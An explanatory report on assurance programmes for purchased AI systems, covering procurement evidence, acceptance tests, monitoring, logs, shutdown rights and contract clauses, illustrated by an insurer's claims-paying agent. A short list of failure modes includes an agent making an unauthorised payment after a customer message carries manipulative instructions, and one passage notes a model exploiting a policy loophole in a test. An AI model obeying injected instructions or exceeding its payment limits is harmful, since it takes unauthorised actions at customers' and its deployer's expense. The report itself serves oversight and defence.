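# Testing, monitoring and safeguards for enterprise AI systems: what an assurance programme includes at procurement, and what catches failures

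## What an assurance programme is and what counts as catching a failure

An assurance programme is the planned set of evidence, tests, monitors, safeguards and contract terms that an organisation uses to justify relying on an AI system it has bought. The system may be a predictive model, which turns a record into a score or category (this loan will default, this student will drop out), or it may be built on a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting likely continuations. Most businesses and public bodies get AI through a contract rather than from their own developers, according to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), which is based on a workshop of vendors, lawyers and procurement staff.

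The word "assurance" comes from accounting. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish it from an audit. An audit examines a system's results, usually after release, and looks for breaches. Assurance also examines how people designed, built and ran the system; it starts earlier and aims at improvement. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. But they assumed, without testing it, that good process leads to better results. That assumption matters to buyers because much of the programme they pay for is process.

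Testing shows how a system behaves on chosen cases before anyone relies on it. Monitoring collects and analyses data from the live system to find failures in real use. Safeguards block, limit or reverse bad actions. They include permission limits, human approval steps, and filters, which automatically block or change inputs or outputs.

### An insurer buys a claims agent

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to answer customers' messages about their claims, 100,000 cases a month. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an agent as a system that receives a goal, breaks it into steps, calls on databases or other software, and repeats the process until it has met the goal. Here that means reading a message about a burst pipe, finding the customer's policy and claim file, checking the terms, writing a reply and, for small claims,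 making the payment. Because the agent can make payments, its mistakes can do harm without a person acting on them, unlike a chatbot's.

The insurer is the buyer (the "deployer" in many laws). It signs with a vendor, the company that sells the finished agent. The vendor probably did not train the agent's LLM and pays a model provider for access to it. Regulators, such as the insurance supervisor and the data protection authority, set duties and may ask for proof that the insurer met them. Within the insurer, assurance work usually falls to several teams. *AI assurance*, guidance from BCS, the British professional body for computing, lists risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit.

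An outside tester, independent of whoever built or runs the system, may join them. *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit, matched 17 organisations, including at least one insurer, with 16 testing firms. The organisers did not ask for access to the test results, so the pilot shows how outside testers work but reveals little about how much they catch. The UK government's AI Security Institute instead tests leading models for ways around their protections. As the business publication Raconteur points out, it does not assess what a model will do in a particular company or industry. That assessment is left to the buyer.

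### What the buyer can see

The insurer usually cannot inspect the model itself. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies software that colleges buy to predict which students will drop out. It reports that vendor contracts generally give the buyer access to the input data and the results, but not to the training methods, internal parameters or design.

The vendor of an LLM-based agent may not see much further. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that almost all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They searched public material and wrote to the companies, so a large insurer that signs a confidentiality agreement might learn more.

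Model providers also publicly disclose less than they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave them an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may be due to the researchers rewriting the questions and adding companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had previously published. No provider adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters to buyers who rely on test scores, because a model trained on the test questions can score higher than its ability warrants.

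*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 fact sheets that vendors completed for American local governments and interviews with 19 people on both sides. Officials wanted help in judging risk, but vendors often treated the form as marketing, and their answers tended to lack the detail on design and testing needed for a decision. Buyers are also partly to blame. Participants at the techUK workshop reported that procurement staff rarely ask for a model card, the developer's short description of a model's uses, tests and limits, because few of them can interpret one.

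### Testing a model and testing a system

Most of what the insurer is buying lies outside the model. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the usual parts of such an application: an input filter, a system prompt containing standing instructions to the model, a store of documents from which the software retrieves relevant passages, the model itself, and an output filter. The claims agent also has tools for looking up files and paying money. The wider system includes the customers, the claims handlers who take over difficult cases, and the rules for when they do.

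Workflow can matter as much as the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) compares two medical trials. In the first, from 2024, doctors with access to the model GPT-4 scored only two percentage points above doctors using conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance, although GPT-4 alone beat the conventional group by 16 points. In the later trial, which used the same cases and scoring, doctor and model assessed each case separately, and the model then synthesised the two assessments. Accuracy was 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. These were separate trials, so the new workflow may not explain the whole change, but nobody could have predicted either result from the model's own score.

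The software that runs an agent's steps is also part of the test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with a flight-booking exercise in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 solved the customer's problem by using a loophole in the airline's policy, but failed the test. An insurer would want to decide in advance whether to count such a result as a pass or a failure.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, but notes that once a system can search the internet, a test meant to measure its memory measures its searching instead. This need not concern the insurer, which cares whether the reply is right. But a right reply can be luck. IMDA warns that an agent can give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong documents, and the next customer may get a wrong answer by the same route. This is why the advice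 is to test outputs from end to end and then test the parts. A buyer who relies only on documents about the model risks what Staufer and colleagues call "false assurance".

### The decision points of a purchase

The engineering association IEEE (2025) has published a procurement standard for public bodies. It covers defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. The insurer can follow the same order, but it needs more points where someone can say no, because the product will keep changing after the insurer signs.

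An assurance programme begins by defining the need and rating the risk. A British cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, ties the depth of testing to possible harm, so a tool that corrects typing errors needs far less testing than one that diagnoses disease. An agent that reports the status of a claim carries low risk and one that pays claims carries more, so the insurer might buy the first and postpone the second. The insurer then states in the tender what evidence bidders must supply and what access to logs and test copies the winner must give, since it will rarely have more bargaining power than at this stage.

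The buyer next checks the vendor's evidence, including who ran the tests, which version they tested, and whose cases they used. *AI Guidance procure with purpose*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, says that if a vendor cannot give adequate assurance for a higher-risk use, the product may be wrong for that use, however well it works elsewhere.

The insurer then runs its own acceptance test to decide whether the agent may be released. The test uses cases like those the insurer handles, with a pass mark fixed beforehand. The cases must be held out, meaning that nobody used them while tuning the system. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent fail or break its rules, usually happens at the same time. If the agent passes, the insurer can start with a shadow run, recording the agent's replies to live messages without sending them. It can then move to a staged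 release, giving the agent to a small share of customers first and increasing that share only if its measured performance stays acceptable.

Once a system is in full use, the programme relies mainly on monitors and safeguards. When the model provider issues a new version, part of the earlier evidence no longer applies. Badagi and colleagues note that an update can change behaviour across every instruction in an application even if the buyer changes nothing, and the British framework calls for new tests whenever the model, its data or the surrounding software changes. Exit is the last decision point and the easiest to neglect. An insurer that has let its claims handlers go cannot switch off the agent that replaced them, even if monitoring reveals failures, because it has no one to take over the work.

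Some purchases go through almost none of this. According to techUK, vendors regularly switch on AI features in products already under contract, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge.

### What can go wrong

The claims agent can fail in at least seven ways:

- A wrong answer: the agent misreads a date and tells a customer that the deadline for a claim has passed.
- An invented policy term: the reply promises a hire car that the policy does not cover.
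- A data leak: the reply contains another customer's bank or medical details.
- An unauthorised payment: the agent pays a claim outside its limits, perhaps because a message contained instructions written to manipulate it.
- Unequal treatment: customers who write in imperfect English get more wrong refusals than others.
- A slow decline after a model update: replies become a little less accurate, and no single one looks alarming.
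- An outage: the agent stops answering.

An outage is obvious within minutes. An invented term is harder to spot because it reads exactly like a real one, and unequal treatment shows up only when many conversations are compared. A slow decline in performance is often called drift, which strictly means a change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Examples include a storm that doubles the number of roof claims and a new policy wording that makes last year's correct answer wrong. A model update changes the system itself, though the customers and policies may stay the same. Drift and system changes need different remedies, so a monitor that cannot distinguish between them is of limited help.

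### Four questions about a catch

A filter that compares replies with the policy text might block the message about the invented hire car before the customer reads it. A claims handler reviewing a sample of conversations might find the message two weeks later, after the customer has rented the car. The customer's complaint might reveal the error after a month, or nobody might ever notice it. An annual report could count the filter, the handler and the complaint as catches, but only the filter would have prevented harm to this customer.

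These cases differ in whether anyone or anything detected the failure, who or what detected it, how soon, and whether detection came before or after harm. At 100,000 cases a month, a late catch is still useful because it can stop the same error from reaching the next thousand customers. The same distinctions apply to tests before release, except that a tester finds a tendency to fail before it has harmed anyone. Finding it prevents harm only if the buyer then repairs the agent or refuses to release it.

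A detection rate is the share of real failures that a test, monitor, filter or reviewer catches. Nobody can calculate it from a list of catches alone, because the list omits the misses. Someone also has to establish the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome, for cases that raised no alarm. A filter that blocks every reply has a perfect detection rate but is useless, so the detection rate should be reported with the false alarm rate, which is the share of good cases wrongly flagged.

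### Controls that exist and catch nothing

A control can be in place, running and documented and still miss the failure it is meant to catch, often because it measures something else. Badagi and colleagues describe how a fabricated reply triggers no error message, so standard monitoring registers a successful response. The insurer's dashboard of uptime and response times would look excellent while customers received invented policy terms.

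In other cases the alert works, but nobody has decided what should happen next. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of practitioners at three workshops for the US standards institute NIST. One complaint was that it is unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". These remarks do not measure how common the problem is, but an alert cannot prevent a failure if no one has the authority to act on it.

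A control can improve the measure used to judge it without reducing the failures it is meant to prevent. McConvey and colleagues took 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario and tried six methods of making a dropout model fairer by adjusting its outputs, under the limits a vendor's contract would impose. The methods moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementations used group size as the sign of disadvantage. The researchers call this outcome "fairness theatre", in which the measures on the dashboard converge while the errors affecting students persist or get worse. The study used one college, a research model and simulated contract limits, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. An insurer could similarly equalise the share of claims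 paid across groups while one group still received most of the wrong refusals.

Whether real programmes do better is a matter of evidence, and the available kinds of evidence answer different parts of the four questions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show in principle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements documents | What laws, standards and contracts expect of a programme | Whether anyone complies, and whether complying helps |
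| Surveys and interviews | What organisations report doing, and their reasons | Whether practice matches the report |
| Statistical theory | How rare or small a failure a test or monitor can detect | Whether live cases fit the assumptions |
| Controlled tests | Detection and false alarm rates where the right answers are known | Performance with real customers and busy staff |
| Live trials | Whether a practice changes results in actual use | Rare failures, and other organisations |
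| Studies of deployed systems | What monitors found over months of use, and how soon | Failures for which nobody established the ground truth |
| Incident records | Who noticed a real failure, how late, and with what harm | How often failures occur, and those that safeguards stopped |

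## Laws, standards and contracts: what buyers are told to require

Most documents that describe an assurance programme do not bind private companies. The US government wrote the most detailed rules for buyers, but they apply to its own agencies. The European Union's AI Act does bind private firms, but its heaviest duties cover only "high-risk" uses. British guidance, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's testing kit are voluntary. An insurer buying a claims agent can still draw on all of them for terms that legislators and large buyers thought worth demanding, and copy much of the wording.

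### Whom the rules bind, and from when

The main American rules are two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 governs how federal agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), governs how they buy it. M-25-22 applies to contracts tendered from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts once an agency renews them. An OECD database entry, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), still listed it as the federal purchasing rule in July 2026. The memorandum exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, so it does not cover some of the AI features that vendors add to ordinary software.

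Two later additions deal with large language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), or M-26-04, carries out a presidential order against ideological bias in government AI and lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, then wrote a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it can be used at once, with formal rulemaking to follow.

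In the EU AI Act, the "provider" is whoever puts the finished system on the market, usually the vendor, and the "deployer" is the buyer. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) lists the provider's duties before selling a high-risk system: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the 2024 text, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

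The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance. An agent that handles burst-pipe claims is probably outside it, so the insurer would get this evidence only by writing it into the contract. The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI serve that purpose, though they were written with public bodies in mind. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a light one for everything else. The clauses cover the subjects of the Act, such as documentation, logs, oversight and audit. They leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer who copies them still has no acceptance test.

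### Rating the risk

In the United States, OMB's M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as one about someone's access to insurance, credit or housing. The label applies whether or not a human oversees the decision. The insurer's claims-paying agent would probably qualify. An agency must stop using high-impact AI if it has not put the minimum practices in place for that use.

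A chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. Agencies can also run pilots of limited scale and duration without meeting the requirements, although they should apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. This exemption makes experiments easier, but it applies when members of the public first deal with the system.

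Britain's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which the government published on 8 September 2026, has teams rate the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. "Rare" means a probability below 5%, and "almost certain" means one above 80%. The scale has no unit, such as per reply or per month, which matters a lot at high volume. If the claims agent invented a policy term in 1% of its replies, the risk would be "rare" for any one reply, yet the insurer would send about 1,000 such replies a month. Multiplication also gives an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare catastrophe (1 × 5), unless the team weights its scores.

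The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* says that AI projects lack the historical data needed to estimate likelihoods, and recommends using expert judgement, experiments and monitoring instead. The first risk score is therefore mostly opinion. Buyers can use it to decide how much testing to pay for, but not as a substitute for testing.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and vendors had difficulty working out when in a purchase to do risk and impact assessments. The timing matters because an assessment finished after the contract is signed cannot change what the tender asked for.

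### The vendor's evidence pack

M-26-04 requires agencies buying an LLM to request at least the developer's acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a channel for reporting bad outputs. Vought notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card. An optional second tier covers the vendor's own bias test results, a description of its filters, and disclosure of any prompts, filters or further training that a vendor has added to another company's model.

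That last item should be compulsory for the insurer, because its vendor built the claims agent that way. The minimum pack would describe the underlying model and perhaps give its benchmark scores, but it wouldn't cover how the finished agent handles claims. The memorandum also acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information it can get depends on how much the original developer is willing to cooperate.

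The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the buyer instructions for use, including the system's declared level of accuracy, but the provider keeps the fuller technical documentation for the authorities. For most listed uses, the provider itself assesses whether the system meets the Act's requirements (the conformity assessment), without an outside body. The mark of conformity on these systems is therefore the provider's own statement, though a false statement has legal consequences.

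A vendor may also offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. Within a stated scope, a certification body examines whether the company has the required policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting faults, but it does not test the product. A vendor could hold a valid certificate while its claims agent misreads one date in twenty, provided the company has a working process for handling such problems. The buyer should check that the scope includes the team and product it is paying for. It should also ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the vendor lists the standard's controls it applies and justifies leaving out the others.

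Evidence about model providers may improve slightly. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under September's voluntary White House Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Buyers are not parties to the Accord, and it gives them no right to the auditors' findings. But a buyer can now ask a vendor whether its model provider has an auditor and request a summary of the results.

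### The right to test, and the missing pass mark

M-25-22 requires agencies to test proposed products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable", and to sign contracts that let them evaluate the system regularly afterwards, for instance every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it has defined itself. The data should be as close as possible to what the system handles in use, and the vendor should not be able to see it. The vendor must provide the access and time that the evaluation needs. Agencies may let the vendor run the tests, but they must then watch closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract may not forbid officials from sharing the results inside the agency.

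M-25-21 allows a weaker form of testing when an agency cannot access the model, code or data. The agency may query the service and observe its answers, or give its evaluation data to the vendor and obtain the results. The insurer could query any product that comes with a test account. Giving the vendor the test cases is riskier, because the vendor can then tune the product to them. OMB tells agencies to make sure that vendors are not training on the test data. A buyer with no other option could hand over half of its cases and keep the rest for the shadow run.

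GSA's clause goes further by giving the government the right to run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. The assessments are optional, so the value of this right depends on whether an agency has the staff and test cases to use it.

No document in this group sets a numerical pass mark. The EU Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but providers choose the thresholds. In Singapore, IMDA's Starter Kit explains how to test an application for problems such as fabricated content, data leaks and hostile prompts, but leaves the acceptable rate to whoever is responsible for the application. Under Britain's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, teams record target values at the planning stage, and the test phase ends with a recommendation to proceed, proceed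 with conditions, or rework the system. Its figures, such as 90% accuracy (which would mean 10,000 wrong replies a month for the insurer) or a gap of no more than 3% between groups, are illustrations.

Rule-makers sensibly leave the acceptable error rate open, because a rate that is tolerable in messages about opening hours would be unacceptable in payments. But this means a buyer can fulfil every duty to test while using a pass mark so low that no product fails. M-25-22 offers a partial remedy in performance-based contracts, which tie payment to measured results. Vought warns agencies to check first that the metrics reflect what the agency wants from the system.

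### Oversight and logs

All the public-sector documents include human oversight, usually without indicating how many cases one reviewer can handle or what share of errors the reviewer should catch. For high-impact uses, OMB requires periodic operator training, a fail-safe where practicable and, when appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal for people harmed by a decision. Under the EU Act, the provider must design a system that people can oversee, which in practice means the buyer receives a stop button and a manual. The buyer, as deployer, must find and assign competent staff with the authority to intervene.

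The British framework is more specific about how staff can overrule or stop the AI. Before release, teams run an operational acceptance test, which checks whether the system works and whether the organisation is ready to run it. They confirm that staff can override a decision, reverse an action and shut the AI down, and measure how long a full shutdown takes. After release, they track the share of decisions that staff override or undo. According to *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a high override rate may point to a poor model or users who do not trust it. The framework also warns that staff who act as a backstop can lose the skills they need for the job. Before accepting the agent, the insurer could ask the vendor to demonstrate a timed shutdown with payments in progress.

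Without adequate logs, nobody can reconstruct a failure. Under the EU Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Contracts need to cover both access and retention, because a buyer may have no access to logs on the vendor's servers, and six months is short for an insurer, whose customers may dispute a refusal much later. Chakraborty recommends that public buyers demand raw logs, evaluation data and a change log good enough to reveal silent updates, and observes that buyers currently negotiate such terms inconsistently. The claims agent's final reply alone would not show why it went wrong, so a useful log would also hold the customer's message, the documents retrieved, each call to a database or payment tool, the filter's decisions and the model version.

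### Notice of changes and incidents

A model update can invalidate the acceptance test, so the buyer needs to know about the update in time to test again. OMB's M-25-22 says only that agencies "should consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. It also encourages them to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the previous version if the new one falls short.

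GSA's clause is firmer. Will reports that it gives the contractor seven calendar days to disclose a material change that makes outputs materially more biased, weakens safety limits, or reduces performance or truthfulness. If those days run from the change itself, an insurer with the same term and 100,000 cases a month could put about 23,000 cases through the altered agent before the notice was due. Disclosure also depends on the vendor noticing the deterioration, and a change that improved the model overall but harmed claims work might never have to be disclosed.

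Early access to the new model deals with this better than notice alone. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that GSA combines notice of a model change with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. It recommends the same structure for private renewals, but cautions that a private company cannot assume it has GSA's bargaining power. With early access, the insurer could run its held-out cases on the old and new models side by side before the new one reached any customer.

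Deadlines for reporting incidents are among the few specific numbers in these documents, but the event that triggers them varies. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. Since the clause is mainly about safeguarding government data, a data leak would normally count. If the AI system invented a policy term, the contractor might not have to report it, although that failure would be more obvious to the customer.

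Under the EU Act, information about incidents flows mostly away from the buyer. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. The provider generally has up to 15 days to report to the authorities, and less for a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must tell deployers when they correct or withdraw a system that breaches the Act. A buyer that wants to hear promptly about failures at the vendor's other customers needs a contract term that defines a failure in its own words, with examples.

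### Audit, data use, suspension and exit

An audit right may allow the buyer to inspect, or only promise it documents. M-25-22 is closer to inspection because it requires contracts to set out the vendor's testing and validation procedures and to let the agency run its own evaluation. Under GSA's clause, contractors show compliance through terms passed down to subcontractors, subcontractors' attestations and records of due diligence. A buyer can use these records to check whether the vendor asked its suppliers the right questions, but not whether the answers were true.

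The rules on data use are stricter. Federal contracts must permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public inputs, or on the resulting outputs, without explicit consent. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA's terms also override conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking. Private buyers should copy the override provision, because otherwise a claims handler who clicks "accept" on a new feature could agree to terms that the insurer's lawyers had rejected.

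The government may suspend use of the LLM at any time. Will notes that the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had satisfactorily dealt with the performance problem, so the final version gives the buyer a stronger right. M-26-04 tells agencies to make their requirements material to payment, which adds financial pressure and supports termination if a vendor refuses to correct a breach.

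M-25-22 requires contract terms that protect against dependence on one vendor, such as data portability and knowledge transfer. It also recommends that agencies decide in advance what would make them retire a system. Under GSA's clause, a contractor dismissed for cause pays decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the affected order's value, so on a $1 million order the buyer would bear any costs above $250,000.

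Vendors object that they cannot promise what their own suppliers refuse to give. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade group for federal contractors, told GSA in August that the draft's duties were unworkable where they extended to developers of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. It also asked for a phased start. GSA conceded some points. The duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the rules on foreign control exempt fully open models, which also publish their code and data, but not open-weight models. The objection applies to ordinary purchases too. The insurer's contract is with its vendor, so a right to early access is of little use if the model provider never granted the vendor early access.

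| Document | What must be tested | By whom | When | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (OMB) | High-impact uses, under conditions that reflect expected real-world results | The agency, or the vendor on the agency's data | Before release, then continuing | None |
| M-25-22 (Vought) | Products on offer, then performance, risks and effectiveness | The agency on its own data, or the vendor under close watch | Before award, then regularly | None |
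| GSA clause (Will) | Nothing compulsory; the government may assess bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | The government | During the contract | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and risk controls | The provider; an outside body in a few cases | Before sale, then monitoring | Provider sets its own |
| EU model clauses | The subjects of the Act; acceptance left to the main contract | The vendor, with audit by the buyer | Before and after delivery | None |
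| *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* | The whole system and the model, in nine modules | The project team, sometimes with outside assessors | Before and after release | Examples only |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI, not the product | A certification body | At certification and follow-up audits | None for the product |
| IMDA's Starter Kit | An LLM application's outputs, then its parts | The developer or buyer | Mainly before release | Tester sets its own |

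### Dense before release, thin on learning

Chakraborty compared the four frameworks that British departments meet most often: the EU AI Act, the UK government's AI Playbook, the OECD's AI principles, and NIST's risk management framework. He divided a system's life into four phases and coded how fully each framework covers each phase.

For the period before release, three of the frameworks received the top code, "dense", and the OECD's principles received "partial". For live operation, the EU Act and the Playbook were coded dense and the other two partial, so the common complaint that official guidance neglects monitoring is only half right. Coverage was thinner for what Chakraborty calls closed-loop learning, in which one organisation's failures lead others to change their designs, tenders and rules. No framework received more than "partial" there, and the NIST and OECD documents received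 "implicit". The EU Act, for example, requires providers to report serious incidents to authorities but creates no structured route for the lessons to reach other buyers.

The handover into live service had the weakest coverage of any phase, with only the EU Act rated even "partial". In Chakraborty's example, a department installs a system that routes incoming letters. During the first weeks, the department records the mix of letters, the accuracy of routing and the time each letter takes to reach a handler, for different groups of people. It then sets the limits that trigger an alert. A department that skips this step can monitor the system for a year without knowing what normal performance looks like.

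Chakraborty wrote the paper alone, and the two phases he found thinly covered are the two that his proposed model adds. Another reader might code some cells of the comparison differently. He also says that nobody has yet measured whether departments following his model detect incidents earlier. The comparison is a reliable enough guide to what the texts contain, and a buyer can use it to find gaps in a contract based on any one of them.

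### Did the required tests take place?

The best-documented example of a legal duty to test is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, which covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. An employer using such a tool must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no limit on the gap, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination law.

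For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law, judged itself exempt or had no such tool.

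Official enforcement also had trouble detecting violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The difference reflects the inspectors' effort more than the employers' conduct, so a low count of violations is not a reliable sign of good practice.

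Federal agencies have struggled with the simpler duty of listing the AI they use. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 inventories agencies had submitted under an earlier order contained incomplete or inaccurate data. An agency cannot test AI that it does not know it is using. The deadline for documenting the newer practices for high-impact uses passed in April 2026. If an agency reports that it met the deadline, that would show that the paperwork exists, which is also roughly what the New York audits measured. None of these checks followed an individual tool to find out whether testing exposed a fault, or whether anyone then repaired the tool or stopped using it.

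Supporters of legal and contractual duties reply, with good reason, that testers need access and someone has to demand it. McConvey and colleagues found that colleges could not inspect their dropout software because their contracts gave them no right to. Outsiders could examine the 18 reports published in New York, and the duty to publish made the absence of reports elsewhere worth investigating. Chakraborty makes a related case for standard government terms, so that each department would not have to negotiate for logs and change records on its own.

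The reply is most convincing for rights that a buyer can exercise itself, such as running hidden test cases or trying the next model before it goes live. It is much less convincing for cards, attestations and certificates, which a buyer can collect without reading. Even the stronger rights cost money to use, because someone at the insurer has to assemble several hundred real claims with agreed correct answers, keep them from the vendor, and be free to run them the week a new model arrives.

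## Surveys and interviews: what organisations say they do

US hospitals provide some of the clearest figures on whether buyers test and monitor AI systems. In 2023 and 2024, the American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey asked them whether they evaluated their predictive models, such as those that estimate an inpatient's risk of getting worse. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers. Among hospitals that used such models in 2024, 82% said they had evaluated at least a few of them for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored models after release.

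Fewer hospitals did this for all or most of their models: 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring. This distinction probably explains a conflict in the 2023 figures. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues give 80% and 73% for the same year's survey, but 63% and 44% for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. The two analyses therefore seem to differ mainly in whether they count hospitals that tested only a few of their models.

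Few hospitals said they did no evaluation in 2024, but 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias. The chief information officer typically filled in the form, and someone else in the hospital may have known, since three-quarters of hospitals said that several bodies shared responsibility for evaluation.

These figures probably overstate how much hospitals test purchased models. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and weighting the answers by size and ownership cannot correct for any higher response rate among hospitals that test. Most hospitals used models from the vendor of their patient records system, but half also used models they had built themselves, and the answers cover both. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, summarising the 2023 study, noted that better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate them. The figures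 also leave out how many patients a test covered, what the pass mark was, and whether any hospital rejected a model as a result. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept questions about AI in this year's questionnaire, so the series can continue.

Interviews with procurement officials help explain why testing is uneven, though they cannot show how common a problem is. According to both Kuehnert and colleagues' interviews and the techUK workshop, some officials lacked either usable evidence or the expertise to interpret it. Most small buyers lack staff who can both produce and interpret such evidence, unlike a hospital with its own modelling team.

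### How teams evaluate agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of agents from the people who build them. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. The main analysis uses the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use. All the survey questions were optional, so the study's best-known percentages are based on smaller groups.

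The first is that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 people answered this question, and 23 of them chose human evaluation, so chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could select several methods, and 52% selected an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs. The 74% therefore shows how many teams use human evaluation, not how many primarily depend on it. In the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. At two companies, the judge scored its confidence in each response, and staff checked the low-confidence responses plus a random sample of the rest.

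"Human evaluation" also covers several practices. An expert may mark test answers during development, an engineer may approve each action before the agent takes it, or an end user may notice that an answer is wrong. For the insurer with the claims agent, the first would be a test, the second a safeguard and the third a complaint.

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 (75%) did without formal benchmarks. The paper defines a benchmark as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, which is close to what a buyer needs for an acceptance test. The 15 teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users. The other five built their own benchmarks, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. A vendor with a working product may therefore have no test set to show a buyer.

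The third figure, based on 60 survey answers, is that 68% of systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Almost half of the 60 take fewer than five. But the number of steps is a poor guide to risk, because the claims agent could read a message, find the policy, check the terms and pay the wrong person in four steps.

### Why teams limit autonomy instead of relying on tests

Good tests were slow and expensive to make. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to work from, and two of them spent months collecting and labelling cases. Other teams adapted their agent so heavily for each client that a test set made for one client was of little use for the next.

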